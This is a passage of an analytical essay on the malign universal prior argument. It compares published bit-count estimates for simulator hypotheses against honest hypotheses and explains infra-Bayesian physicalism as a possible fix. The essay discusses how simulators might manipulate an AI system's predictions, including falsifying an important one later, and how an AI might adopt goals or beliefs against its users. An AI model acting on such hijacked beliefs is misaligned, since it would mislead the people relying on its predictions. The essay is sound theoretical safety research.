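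The critic also doubted that simulators would make the effort. They would have to search many possible universes for important uses of the prior, only to gain a small influence over somebody else's beliefs, and might prefer to use their computing power to run happy copies of themselves. Long running times don't lengthen the program, but they can discourage the inhabitants and so raise C. Christiano pointed out that if the work is too hard in nine universes out of ten, C rises by only 3.3 bits. He took more seriously the possibility that good predictions require an exact simulation of our history, which might take so much computation that the real universal prior would be harmless on real data.

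Simulators could use fewer resources on average by acting only with some probability. A 1% chance of acting lowers their weight by 6.6 bits. Cohen objected that this lowers the expected benefit too: someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes gains nothing by buying them with a probability of 1%. Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to weight. Simulators with 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis have 99.9% of the probability. If they act only half the time, they have 500 times its weight and still 99.8% of the probability. In case A, they could act with a probability of one in a million and still be 150 bits ahead, but in case B they have no lead to give up.

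### Late start times

Simulators need time to evolve, work out their physics and study other universes. A participant in another discussion in 2018 thought that writing down such a late start time would take a huge number of bits.

A typical late moment takes many bits to specify. Our camera's start time took 69 bits to the nearest millisecond and would take 202 in Planck units. But simulators can choose when to broadcast, and as Xu notes, some very large numbers have short descriptions. The inhabitants can work out that 10^100 is one of these numbers and have their broadcast ready by that step. If they need longer, 10^1000 takes only one more symbol. Their universe has to last that long, and they have to keep control of the channel.

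The participant then suggested a trigger. The program would watch one place and begin printing after a certain pattern appears there, so the inhabitants could take as long as they liked. The pattern has to be long enough that it won't appear by chance first. If the place produces 10^30 random-looking bits before the inhabitants are ready, a given 100-bit pattern will appear about once by chance. A given 120-bit pattern has less than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

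Writing out 120 arbitrary bits could take more bits than specifying the start time they replace. A trigger saves bits only if it is long but has a short description, like the first fifty prime numbers in binary. A long run of 1s would be even shorter to describe, but it wouldn't work in the Game of Life, because an undisturbed square of four live cells stays alive forever and could set off the trigger by accident.

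Another participant noted that the honest hypothesis also needs a start time, and can use any method that the simulator hypothesis uses. The simulators have an advantage because they can deliberately produce a trigger. Our camera's first frames presumably contain nothing to distinguish them from other events in the universe, unless somebody arranges otherwise.

Wyeth counts late start times among the obstacles for Adversaria, and thinks the simple solutions run into another. "Start when intelligent life appears" requires a definition of intelligence, and an honest program with that definition could use it to find the predictor directly. Testing for a list of primes seems to avoid this problem, because the program only checks for a string of bits. But the inhabitants have to guess the pattern and the place, which raises C.

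### Crossing the camera off both sides

In 2021 Cohen argued that the bits specifying the camera's location cancel out, because simulators who want to influence many predictions have to single out our camera's stream from all the others, just as an honest program does. The remaining bits are those needed to narrow the universal prior down to important streams. The simulators do this by evolving, choosing to interfere and finding the right channel, while Cohen's scanning program would do it directly.

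Christiano thought this made a small number look like the difference between two giant ones. He said the relevant number of bits is just log2 of the number of predictions the simulators want to influence. They can look at a simulated world, see which inductors matter and copy their inputs. Their program doesn't need the code that an honest program needs to read a particular camera.

Cohen replied that a shorter list of targets doesn't help the simulators on average. If they target only 1% of the predictions, S falls by 6.6 bits, but there is a 99% chance that ours isn't among them. If different civilizations choose different lists, only 1% of the lists include our prediction, which adds the 6.6 bits back.

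The invented numbers fit both accounts. Suppose the honest programs for all important streams have combined weight 2^-1,300. The honest program for our camera has weight 2^-1,400, so our stream's share is 2^-100. Simulators who divide their efforts in the same proportions also give it a share of 2^-100, which is the S of 100 bits in the table. The honest total is then 1,300 + 100 = 1,400 bits, and the simulator total in case A is 1,130 + 100 = 1,230 bits.

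The 100 bits cancel, as Cohen said. The simulators win in case A because 1,130 is less than 1,300, meaning that they control more of the prior's weight than all the honest programs for important streams combined. Christiano stated the condition in similar terms in an earlier exchange.

The bits that specify the other universe's laws cancel too, if we assume that a universe with simulators also contains inductors that guide important decisions. An honest program for one of those inductors' streams needs the same 900 bits of laws. If it needs another 400 bits to locate the stream, its weight is 2^-1,300, which accounts for the combined weight assumed above. With the 900 bits removed from both sides, the comparison in case A is between 230 bits for using a channel and 400 bits for picking out an important inductor. In case B, it is between 460 bits and 400. Simpler laws wouldn't change either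 result, because they would increase the weight of that universe's important streams by the same factor as the weight of the simulators' predictions, and our camera's share would shrink to match.

The dispute is therefore over which is shorter to describe, an important prediction problem or a pattern that an advanced civilization can produce. Christiano finds it hard to imagine a test for important predictions with no simpler counterpart that a civilization could satisfy on purpose. Cohen thinks the two descriptions are similar in length. A program that scans for messages has to recognize them, decide which one counts if there are several, and convert that message from its physical form into bits.

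A participant in the discussion about triggers had offered another defense of the honest side, arguing that if predicting a stream is often useful, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should provide a short description of the stream. Christiano answered that a camera guiding a robot's decisions is more important than other places on Earth but no simpler to describe.

He seems right that simulators have more freedom, since they can adapt to whichever test is shortest. But the test also has to pick out their message. A program that reads from the highest-energy events in a universe will print noise if an exploding star releases more energy than the simulators' experiment. The simulators also have to know or guess which test the program uses.

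### A channel its users can't see

Cohen doubts that the inhabitants could do this. They exist on the machine's working tapes. The output tape is write-only, so nothing written there affects their world, and they can't learn how their actions change the output. For every machine that writes a 1 in response to some event, an equally likely machine writes a 0 in response to the same event.

He argues that simple places are the worst to try. If the data could be read from a simple place in the inhabitants' universe, a much simpler machine could probably print the same data. A universe that has a lot of weight after many observations is therefore likely to output something complex, and its inhabitants could control that output only by reshaping the parts of their world they care about most. Cohen adds that if people believe someone is running their world only because its output has been correct,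 they would regard a deliberate error as suicide.

Christiano replies that the inhabitants don't need to know the channel, only to guess it correctly often enough for C to stay small. Uncertainty about which symbol is 0 and which is 1 also halves the weight of the honest hypothesis, so it doesn't change the odds. If a channel flips the bits, it flips the whole stream, and the early data rule out that program long before the decision the inhabitants wanted to influence.

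He also rejects the idea that someone might switch the world off, because the universal prior is a mathematical object and nobody has to run all its programs. People only reason about what the programs would print. But he concedes that the world's inhabitants may see no reason to act for the sake of people who only reason about them. If few civilizations act for this reason, C rises, and if none do, the argument fails.

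Cohen still thought the behavior too strange for rational agents. A rational gambler who can choose between a certain prize of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1 doesn't flip a coin and then act as if the risky prize were certain to be 1. He suspected that the argument requires several such mistakes, each adding a few bits to C. Christiano answered that guessing at random is one of the inhabitants' options, so their best strategy must do at least as well. Cohen conceded that writing a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere does make it more likely to be printed, because the inhabitants can expect their universe's output to be simple relative to their world. But he still thought their control would be slight.

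In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), nostalgebraist raises a related problem about timing. No computable universe can contain a perfect use of the universal prior, so simulators can study only people who use an approximation. To see how these people treat the simulators' universe, the simulators must simulate a world that runs a simulation of the simulators themselves. This inner copy always lags behind the original. By the time it reaches the moment when the program reads the simulators' output, that moment is already in the simulators' past.

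He added that people who need answers in a reasonable time would choose an approximation that favors fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe is slow. One commenter replied that simulators could use general reasoning instead of a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it will choose between them without hiring copies of all ten. nostalgebraist answered that in a system that refers to itself, a small error in the approximation may change the whole outcome. Neither side had a formal model, so C could be a few bits or large enough to reverse the result in case A.

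### Adversaria's physics against a pointer

Wyeth compares the number of bits needed to specify Adversaria's laws with the number needed to point to the predictor's planet. Predictoria's laws cancel out of this comparison because the honest program needs them to run that universe and the simulators need them to single it out.

Wyeth at first rejected the argument because Adversaria also has to specify the planet. He changed his mind because Adversaria's simulators are interested only in decision-makers, which already determines most of the pointer. A program that models the true physics, by contrast, has to exclude all the stars and dust clouds from which the data might have come.

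Wyeth then argues that this saving can't be much larger than the number of bits needed to specify Adversaria's physics. Adversaria's laws fill a universe with intelligent life, so given those laws, "intelligence" should have a short description. An honest program could therefore include the laws as a definition of intelligence and use it to find the predictor's planet. If so, the simulators' program could never be much shorter than the honest one. But the honest program would also need code that turns one universe's inhabitants into a test for life under different laws, and Wyeth doesn't estimate how long that code would be.

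With the invented numbers, his comparison favors the honest hypothesis in both cases, because Adversaria's laws take 900 bits to specify and the simulators could save at most 400 bits on the bridge rule. It disagrees with the earlier result for case A because it includes the full 1,000 bits for our laws in the simulators' total. Christiano's simulators save bits on our laws as well as on the bridge rule, since they ignore universes without important inductors. Christiano's count seems more complete, because anyone who has a reason to skip lifeless dust clouds has the same reason to skip lifeless universes.

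Several of Wyeth's other obstacles raise the simulators' total. Adversaria needs a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care a lot about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. If Predictoria isn't simple, the simulators must run far more simulations to include it, which raises S. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators, although none of them can compute the universal prior and they may struggle to reason about one another.

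Xu describes a way for simulators in different universes to coordinate while losing few bits. If the simulators in 100 equally simple universes want different things, those in each universe can act with a probability of 1%. Each universe then loses 6.6 bits, but together they have as much weight as one universe whose simulators are certain to act.

The probabilities of independent conditions multiply, so the bits they contribute to C add up. Four conditions that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance would make C about 40 bits, ten more than in case A. Reversing the result in case A would take more than 170 additional bits, or about seventeen further conditions with the same chance.

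## Published estimates in bits

Cases A and B used invented numbers. Between 2016 and 2022, Christiano, Xu, Cohen and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy published guesses at some of the real values. Most are intuitions from essays, online discussions and an interview, and only Xu started from programs that someone had written and measured.

In his original 2016 argument, Christiano gives no figure for the complexity of the camera's data and says only that it is "reasonably high". He suggests that a few tens of bits would specify the simulators' whole part of the universal prior. He also guesses that this part could have a weight of more than one in a million or one in a billion among programs that do anything interesting, which corresponds to at most 20 or 30 bits. This second estimate excludes the bits needed for a program to do anything interesting.

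### The simulators' universe

Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four states can probably run a universe hospitable to life. If such a machine has one tape and two symbols, we can compute its size in bits from its table of rules, which has an entry for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With four states there are eight entries with 16 options each, so the table takes 32 bits. With two states it takes 12.

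These tables fit Christiano's "few tens of bits", but a table's size also depends on the number of symbols. A four-state machine with six symbols needs 134 bits. Christiano doesn't name a machine of any size that produces life. In a story he wrote for Cohen in 2021, which he says isn't particularly realistic, the inhabitants of a universe discover that a machine with 22 states runs their world. With two symbols, that machine's table would take 284 bits.

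In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu gives an itemized estimate for the Game of Life. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code for a task have produced versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes. Xu uses the 6-byte version, and reports that a friend who wrote the 96-byte one thinks it contains closer to 4 bytes of information. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern (one bit for each cell of an eight-by-eight square) and at most 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals.

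Xu correctly adds 6, 8 and 2 bytes to get 16 bytes, or 128 bits. With his friend's correction, the total would be 14 bytes, or 112 bits. Xu then widens the estimate to between 10 and 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

The individual estimates are less certain than their total. Half of the 16 bytes describe a starting pattern that is supposed to lead to intelligent life. Xu's evidence is that a pattern of ten cells can grow forever, and that one of twelve cells can copy itself in a variant of the game. Neither comes close to a civilization that studies other universes, and Xu says he isn't an expert.

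The choice of programming language matters even more. The 32-, 39- and 96-byte programs would give totals of 336, 392 and 848 bits. The highest exceeds 112 bits by 736 bits, about twice the 366 bits that the camera's coordinates took.

Xu uses the shortest program because simulators can concentrate on inductors whose version of the universal prior favors their universe. This is sensible for choosing targets, but someone assessing the risk to their own inductor has to measure program length on that inductor's machine. If the Game of Life takes 96 bytes on that machine, the simulators in Xu's example need 106 bytes, although a different universe might have a shorter program there.

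### The output channel

Two bytes can distinguish at most 65,536 ways of reading the grid. Xu thinks that is enough because the cell takes almost no information to specify and the interval can be any large number with a short description. If the first reading comes after one full interval, the same number also sets a late start time. His 16-byte estimate doesn't include the chance that the inhabitants guess the right cell and interval, or that they choose our camera's stream.

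Cohen's 2021 estimates for the channel are 18 bits for the condition that the machine hasn't started printing before the inhabitants are ready, and 40 bits for a correct guess about an output they can control. Christiano asked whether the second estimate was for the simplest channel that an advanced civilization could control with modest resources. Cohen replied that control alone might take only one or five bits on some definitions, but that the inhabitants also have to be right about how their signal becomes a string of bits. After thinking about it in Christiano's terms, Cohen lowered the 40 bits to 25 and his range from 18–150 to 15–60.

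Christiano had used much larger numbers earlier in the same discussion. He asked Cohen to imagine every way of adding an output rule to a known physics, and supposed "arbitrarily" that a fraction 2^-1000 of these rules would read a particular camera. He suggested that perhaps 2^-600 would read from the highest-energy events in the universe, which a civilization could influence. These fractions correspond to 1,000 bits for the camera and 600 for the simulators' channel.

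Only this pair of figures puts the camera and the channel on the same scale, but Christiano meant it to explain the comparison, not to measure either side. His 600 bits are about ten times Cohen's original 58 bits for the channel and nearly forty times Xu's 16.

### A megabyte of observations

Xu compares his 16 bytes with the information in an inductor's observations. He argues that if someone uses the universal prior for an important decision, their data will show that they use the prior, that the decision is important and which universal machine they have chosen. He estimates that the observations contain at least a megabyte of information (about 8 million bits), and infers that every program left after conditioning on them is at least a million bytes long. The simulators' universe needs at most 1,000 of those bytes, and the rest could specify details that make its inhabitants more likely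 to care about this particular decision.

Xu concedes that this estimate has "some cart-horse issues". The main problem is that the amount of information people can read in the data may be far greater than the length of the shortest program that prints it. For example, a program of a few hundred bytes can print a megabyte of the digits of π.

The length of the honest hypothesis sets an upper limit on the length of a competing simulation hypothesis. If our physics takes the 16,000 bits Hutter guessed and the bridge rule takes another 16,000, a program of 32,000 bits (4,000 bytes) accounts for everything in the camera's footage except the results of chance. Photon noise may well add millions of bits, but both hypotheses need the same ones, so they provide no extra bits for describing helpful features of the simulators' universe.

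The megabyte is also hard to reconcile with Xu's other figures. He estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine that suits a given group of simulators, and that perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important. Ignoring all the others saves the simulators 20 to 30 bits for the machine and 10 for the decision. (In a discussion in 2018, Christiano gave the example that if one string in a quadrillion is important to influence, simulators save about 50 bits by copying only those strings.)

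Two of the three facts on Xu's list therefore account for at most 40 of the 8 million bits. The third is that someone uses the universal prior. Xu estimates that specifying a universe with intelligent beings takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, and such beings might well discover the prior. Nearly the whole megabyte would then have to be instructions for finding and reading one inductor's data in that universe. The coordinates of a place and time in our observable universe took 366 bits, or about 46 bytes, so the decoding rule would have to be about the length of a long novel.

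### Ninety-six bits against thirty

Of the four, only Cohen gives item-by-item estimates for both a simulator program and an honest rival, his program that searches all possible worlds for data streams that feed important decisions.

| Item | Point estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Beings capable of the scheme emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| 2. The machine hasn't started its output yet | 18 | 10–30 |
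| 3. They guess correctly which output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| 4. They decide to output important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| 5. They decide to falsify a prediction later | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Sum of items 1 to 5** | **96** | **47–277** |
| 6. Direct search program | 30 | 18–100 |

The 30 bits don't include our camera's share of the important streams, which Cohen leaves out because it is the same on both sides. He also leaves out the bits a program needs to do more than print nothing or endless zeros, because he doesn't know how many it needs and they too would be the same on both sides. Neither total is therefore the length of a complete program. The useful result is the 66-bit difference, which makes the direct search about 7 × 10^19 times as probable as the simulators.

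Each of Cohen's ranges is a 50% confidence interval for the point estimate he would give after an hour of thinking alone and writing down his reasoning, not for the true length. After that hour, he might still be close to his first guess even if it was far off.

He adds that the ranges are "fairly correlated", which affects how we should combine them. If all six items are at the low end, the direct search leads by 47 − 18 = 29 bits. If they are all at the high end, it leads by 277 − 100 = 177 bits. The simulators lead only if item 6 falls higher in its range than items 1 to 5 do in theirs, and by at most 53 bits, when items 1 to 5 are at their lowest and item 6 is at its highest.

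Cohen's revision of item 3 reduces the simulators' sum to 81 bits and the direct search's lead to 51 bits. If every item is at the same end of its range, the lead is now 26 or 87 bits, depending on which end, so he still favors the direct search either way.

Christiano's objection to the table makes more difference than the revision does. Item 6 searches many possible worlds, whereas items 1 to 3 start from one universe and rely on its inhabitants to guess the channel. Christiano proposed replacing those three items with another program that searches possible worlds for a pattern a civilization made to influence the prior. Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits. His "very preliminary first take" was that the lengths of the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

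If we use the figure of 15, the search for deliberate patterns needs between 15 and 45 bits. Items 4 and 5 add 20, so the simulators' total is between 35 and 65 bits. The direct search still needs fewer bits, but the difference could be as small as five.

Christiano also thought the new search could largely skip item 4, because a deliberate pattern exists only where somebody has already decided to make one. Without item 4, the simulators' total is between 20 and 50 bits. The odds could now be anywhere from about 1,000 to one for the simulators to about a million to one for the direct search. Christiano expected the search for deliberate patterns to be clearly simpler, but he didn't say by how many bits.

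They also disagreed about the inhabitants' motives. Items 4 and 5 together imply that only about one civilization in a million tries to influence the prior in the way Christiano describes. Christiano called that "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible" and saw no reason to count the two decisions separately. Cohen explained that he assigned five bits to item 5 because he estimated that 31 out of 32 civilizations that try to control their output do so only to survive, believing that a wrong bit would end their world.

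### A hundred bits off the hypothesis

Kosoy gave her figure in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 podcast interview by Daniel Filan. She describes simulators who write an AI system's observations into their universe's equivalent of electron spins, which need a much simpler bridge rule than the pixels of a camera. "Maybe you shave down a hundred bits off your hypothesis complexity," she says. That would multiply the hypothesis's odds by 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

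Kosoy doesn't derive the figure of a hundred bits, which seems to illustrate how quickly a modest saving produces overwhelming odds. A hundred bits would not be an unreasonably large saving on the bridge rule, since Hutter needed 111 bits just to pick out one person from a list, and the camera's coordinates took more than three times as many. Kosoy thinks the translation from quantum fields to a camera's view is "something monstrous", but she doesn't say how many bits it takes.

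The odds of 2^100 hold only if the hundred bits are the difference between two complete hypotheses. If they are only the saving on the bridge rule, the simulators' other losses have to be subtracted. These losses total about 70 bits if we take Cohen's figure of 20 bits for the inhabitants' decisions and add 50 bits for picking out our camera, assuming it is one of 10^15 equally attractive targets. The remaining 30 bits would still give the simulators odds of about a billion to one, if their physics is as simple as ours and their guess about the channel takes no extra bits.

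Wyeth's more recent *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* has no bit counts for either program. He thinks that even if all the scheme's conditions hold, Adversaria "doesn't drastically beat out alternatives a priori".

### Subtracting one estimate from another

| Estimate | What it counts | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2016 | The simulators' part of the prior, among programs that do anything interesting | at most 20 or 30 |
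| Xu | Game of Life rules, starting pattern and sampling rule | 128 (80–8,000) |
| Xu | Information in the inductor's observations | about 8 million |
| Xu | Saving from targeting suitable machines and important decisions | 30–40 |
| Christiano, 2018 | Saving if one string in a quadrillion is important | 50 |
| Christiano, 2021 | Reading a camera, given the physics (arbitrary number) | 1,000 |
| Christiano, 2021 | Reading the highest-energy events, given the physics (arbitrary number) | 600 |
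| Cohen, revised | Items 1 to 5, above an unknown baseline | 81 |
| Cohen | Direct search program, above the same baseline | 30 |
| Kosoy | Saving from a simpler bridge rule | 100 |

Xu's 128 bits and the 16,000 bits that Hutter guessed for our physics refer to different machines, because Hutter's guess was not for the compact programming language that Xu chose. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't show that the simulators lead by 15,872 bits.

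The 128-bit figure also excludes our camera's share of the inhabitants' output. If our physics takes 16,000 bits, a vast number of other worlds have equally short descriptions. Inhabitants who divide their efforts in proportion to the universal prior will give our world a tiny share, which removes most of the apparent lead. They can avoid part of this loss by ignoring worlds without important inductors, but we can't tell how much from Xu's figure.

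Some estimates transfer between machines more easily than others. If one civilization in a million attempts the scheme, that adds 20 bits on any machine, although changing the machine may change which universes have the most weight, and their civilizations may behave differently. Program lengths can change much more. Cohen's direct search needs an interpreter, which Python provides as the exec command. In a language without such a command, the programmer has to write the interpreter, and its extra length could easily exceed Cohen's lead of 51 bits.

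### What an explicit program would establish

The length of any program that prints the right data is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. To get such a bound for the honest hypothesis, someone would have to fix a universal machine first, so that they couldn't choose one with a convenient instruction for finding cameras. They would then need a complete set of physical laws and a starting state, which physicists don't have.

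A bound on the bridge rule alone is more realistic. Someone could take a simulated physics as given, build a working sensor and memory inside it, and write code that finds the memory and prints its contents. The code would have to include the start time, the tracking and the decoding, with none of these supplied by hand during the run. In the Game of Life, the programmer could test the code by checking whether the printed bits match those in the simulated memory. Finding a sensor on a small grid would be easier than finding one among 10^24, but the programmer could account for this by adding an index of about 80 bits, without knowing its digits.

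Nobody could check the program by running it for our own universe. The bound would depend on either a proof that the code works, or tests in smaller worlds and an argument that the same code would work in a larger one.

Even a verified program would settle only part of the comparison. If the honest hypothesis had a working program of 20,000 bits, its weight would be at least 2^-20,000. Showing that it outweighs the simulators would also require a lower bound on the length of every simulator program, including the bits for its inhabitants' choices. Writing more programs can't supply that bound, because a shorter one may always remain undiscovered. Showing that the simulators outweigh the honest hypothesis would require a lower bound on the length of every honest program, and evidence that the inhabitants of some universe would copy our camera's stream.

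Christiano claims that even simple interpreters are far longer than the simplest universes. This would be much easier to test, because a programmer could write an interpreter and a simple universe in the same language and compare their lengths in bits. Xu's list gives lengths for the rules of the Game of Life, but not for a starting pattern known to produce life. Neither Christiano nor Cohen gives a length for an interpreter.

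Cohen's point estimates imply that the whole direct search is only 12 bits longer than a universe in which the simulators emerge. If the interpreter alone were hundreds of bits longer than such a universe, his lead of 51 bits would vanish. But Christiano's proposed search for deliberate patterns would need an interpreter too, so if the simulators also depended on such a search, the interpreter's length would cancel out.

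## Whether an inductor needs bridge rules at all

The bridge rule makes the honest hypothesis longer because the universal prior counts only programs that print the inductor's own data. An inductor that uses this prior is Cartesian, meaning that its hypotheses are directly about its own observations, as if it stood outside the world. Physicists don't state their theories that way. Quantum field theory describes fields, and a physicist has to work out separately what a particular camera will record.

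If a better inductor could use theories in the form physicists do, the location cost would be an artefact of Solomonoff's setup, and so would much of the simulators' advantage. If the cost applies in some form to every reasoner, it is evidence, and we should take the simulator hypothesis as seriously as the inductor does. Researchers call the search for such an inductor "naturalized induction", which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as the problem of learning models of the world that include the learner.

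### This agent or a clump of dust

Xu attributes the simulators' advantage partly to the universal prior's odd notion of simplicity. Kosoy thinks the prior is not to blame, and that a reasoner is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, is Cartesian, and can work out what civilizations in other simple universes would want. Any powerful reasoner needs some preference for simplicity, so a neural network or a prior that penalizes running time could be vulnerable too. She argues that relying on a system to be too weak to think about other civilizations is dangerous, because a stronger version may be able to. The remaining option is to change the Cartesian setup.

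In her interview with Filan, Kosoy compares two explanations an AI system might give for the data it receives. In the ordinary explanation, it is a "completely random fact" that the system is this agent rather than another agent or a clump of dust in outer space, and the hypothesis has to specify that fact. In the explanation involving simulators, the system receives this agent's data because the simulators want to influence this agent.

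She also tells a story about a highly intelligent being that wakes in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards call it the Holy One and ask it to save their world. It soon understands the world's laws, but they don't explain why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. The existence of simulators would explain this, since they would choose to simulate the Holy One's point of view. A milkmaid who reasoned the same way would be less convinced, because simulators have little reason to target her.

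The Holy One and the milkmaid can know all the same facts about their world, including that the Holy One exists, and still disagree about whether their world is a simulation. This disagreement counts against the Cartesian setup, because neither has evidence about the world that the other lacks.

Kosoy's second symptom does not involve simulators. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. A Cartesian AI system would take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of physics changes at that moment. The honest hypothesis already produces the pixels, so adding an exception for when they are all black takes few extra bits. If it takes 20, the altered hypothesis has about a millionth of the original's weight, and earlier footage doesn't count against it. A physicist would give it far less weight, because the laws of physics are stated in terms of fields, and an exception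 to them would have to describe the camera in those terms.

An inductor loses at most one bit for each bit of the true program's length, so a long bridge rule may do it little harm. Kosoy and her co-author Alexander Appel argue that the harm can be much greater for an agent that has to act in order to learn. If the agent gets a reward only for entering the right password, a 20-bit password adds only 20 bits to the hypothesis, but finding it can take about a million attempts.

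### Surprise at being a predictor

Wyeth used to think the universal prior is a sound way to reason, so if it predicts interference from simulators, we should expect that interference too. He changed his mind after conversations with Kosoy and others. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he explains that Solomonoff induction has no built-in expectation that a predictor is computing it. We know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it. The universal prior doesn't include this knowledge, so it would assign a low probability to "running inside of a robot". Wyeth thinks this low probability seems inappropriate and might lead the inductor to radical conclusions.

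Wyeth compares Christiano's argument to an argument for God addressed to a Cartesian dualist, who holds that minds are separate from matter. The argument for God starts from the claim that it seems unlikely you would be a conscious, thinking being and not a rock. A conscious creator who wanted beings like Himself to exist would explain this. You should therefore work out what He wants and do it, or He might overturn the natural order as a punishment. Wyeth shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists." The first step is wrong if only thinking beings can ask the question, because then you could never have found yourself to be a rock.

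An inductor that assumed its own existence could rule out stars and dust clouds as recipients of its data, but it would still have to locate itself among all the inductors. In the earlier example, picking out one important inductor took 50 bits, but simulators who divide their efforts among the same inductors lose those bits too. On Wyeth's account, then, the artefact is the part of the location cost that separates inductors from everything else, which the simulators avoid.

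Wyeth adds that a real robot could only approximate Solomonoff induction, and he doesn't know whether the argument applies to an approximation.

### How infra-Bayesian physicalism works

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel published an alternative called infra-Bayesian physicalism. It is a theory of agents, which choose actions as well as make predictions. Its hypotheses describe the world from outside, and the agent then looks for itself in that world.

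An ordinary Bayesian gives each event a single probability, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, roughly, a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set. This lets it handle uncertainty that has no definite probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

Suppose the even-numbered bits of a data stream follow a simple rule and the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern the agent has never considered. Kosoy explains to Filan that an ordinary Bayesian may then fail to learn even the simple rule, because its wrong guesses about the odd bits distort the weights of its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the rule for the even bits and leave the odd bits unconstrained. An agent inside the world needs such partial hypotheses because it is smaller than the world and can't hold a complete description of it.

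Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the possible histories of the universe and a table that gives an output for every program. The agent doesn't know most of the table's entries, just as a person who has written a program may not know what it will print. The two parts of the belief are linked. If a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation, the agent may be unsure of the result but confident that the screen will show it.

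A procedure called the bridge transform uses these links to work out which programs the universe is running. It counts a program as running if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a hypothesis gives a lamp a 90% chance of being on if the output is 1 and a 20% chance if it is 0. These chances differ by 70 percentage points, so the probability that the universe is running the program is at least 70%. If the lamp had the same chance of being on either way, it would give the agent no reason to think that the program is running.

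The result is only a minimum, because a more detailed description of the world might show the program running somewhere the hypothesis leaves out. The agent can therefore be sure that a program is running but can never rule it out.

The bridge transform also shows why a hypothesis can't just assign a single probability to each output. The transform swaps one possible output for another and checks whether the result still fits the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis assigns output 1 a probability of exactly 60%. Any swap changes that figure, so the result no longer fits, and the program counts as running no matter what the lamp does. In Kosoy's example, the universe always counts as running 2+2. If the hypothesis leaves the probability of each output open, a swap can conflict only with the physical part, which is the part the test is meant to check.

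Finally, the agent looks for its own source code, the program that takes its past observations and actions and returns its next action. A program can obtain its own code by a standard programming trick. To test whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers two cases, one in which its program responds to the input "red room" by raising its left hand and one in which it responds by raising its right. If the physical world under the hypothesis differs between the two cases, the universe is running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

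### What happens to the pointer

A clump of dust doesn't run the agent's program, so no part of the hypothesis has to rule it out. The agent needs its source code for the search, but it uses the same code with every hypothesis, so the code's length doesn't favor any of them.

The counting bound still limits any hypothesis that specifies one place out of N, but a physicalist hypothesis doesn't specify one. It can describe a universe that runs the agent's program with a red room as input and also with a green room, without specifying which room the agent will see.

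The number of copies doesn't matter either, whereas in UDASSA it adds to an observer's weight. Kosoy doubts that anyone can count copies consistently. Two servers running the same AI system in separate rooms may look like two copies, but it is less clear how many copies there are if one computer performs every calculation twice to catch errors.

Under the theory, an agent's goals must be about which programs the universe runs and what they output. Since the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running, and it always plans for the worst case, a preference for some program not to run would have no effect. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never makes things worse by the agent's standards, a requirement they call the monotonicity principle. This implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome. People can easily imagine worse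 ones, and Kosoy regards this conflict as the strongest objection to the theory.

The table shows how much of the theory Kosoy and Appel had established by 2022.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The bridge transform exists for every hypothesis and preserves the original belief about physics and programs | Proved for finite sets |
| For a program with two outputs, the difference between the two physical predictions sets the minimum probability that it is running | Proved |
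| Where a clean boundary between agent and environment does exist, a physicalist agent does as well as a Cartesian one | Proved under certain conditions |
| A simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses | Not yet defined |
| Limits on how much an agent loses while it learns | Not yet proved |
| Agents in the same universe come to share the same beliefs | Conjecture without a precise statement |

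The missing simplicity prior matters most for the location cost. Without it, nobody can compare the lengths of the honest hypothesis and the simulator hypothesis in the new setting. A physicalist hypothesis also needs a link from physics to computations, and Kosoy and Appel give no figure for its length. Kosoy told Filan that the agent starts with many possible links and narrows them down with evidence.

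The last row is the agreement theorem that Kosoy hopes to prove. The original theorem, by the economist Robert Aumann, says that two Bayesians who start with the same prior and know each other's conclusions can't go on disagreeing. It doesn't apply to Cartesian agents, because each has a different prior, about its own observations. Physicalist agents could start with the same prior about the world. If Kosoy is right, an AI system couldn't become convinced that it lives in a simulation while its user, with the same evidence, reasonably believed otherwise.

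A Cartesian agent might also discover physicalism for itself. The universal prior gives some weight to every computable method of prediction, including a physicalist's. But a program that uses the physicalist's method has to contain the agent's source code, which may be long for a very capable agent. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent based on the universal prior, would need infinitely long code, because no computer can carry out its calculations. Kosoy thinks an agent with access to a computer might avoid this problem by running a shorter version of itself. She isn't sure that this would make the agent safe, since the physicalist reasoner inside it could have goals of its own.

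### Within thirty bits

A reviewer of Xu's post predicted that the simulators would stop being a problem once someone worked out how an inductor should reason about its own place in the world. Christiano didn't see how this would help, and thought that someone who used ordinary mathematics to estimate features of the universal prior would run into similar trouble. Kosoy answered that infra-Bayesian physicalism helps because its hypotheses need no bridge rules, so simulator hypotheses would still exist but would lose their astronomical advantage.

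Christiano agreed that this would remove one of the simulators' advantages but did not think it would solve the problem. The simulators would still benefit from the anthropic update, since they could keep ignoring unimportant data streams. He thought that ruling out the simulators would require a decision-based approach.

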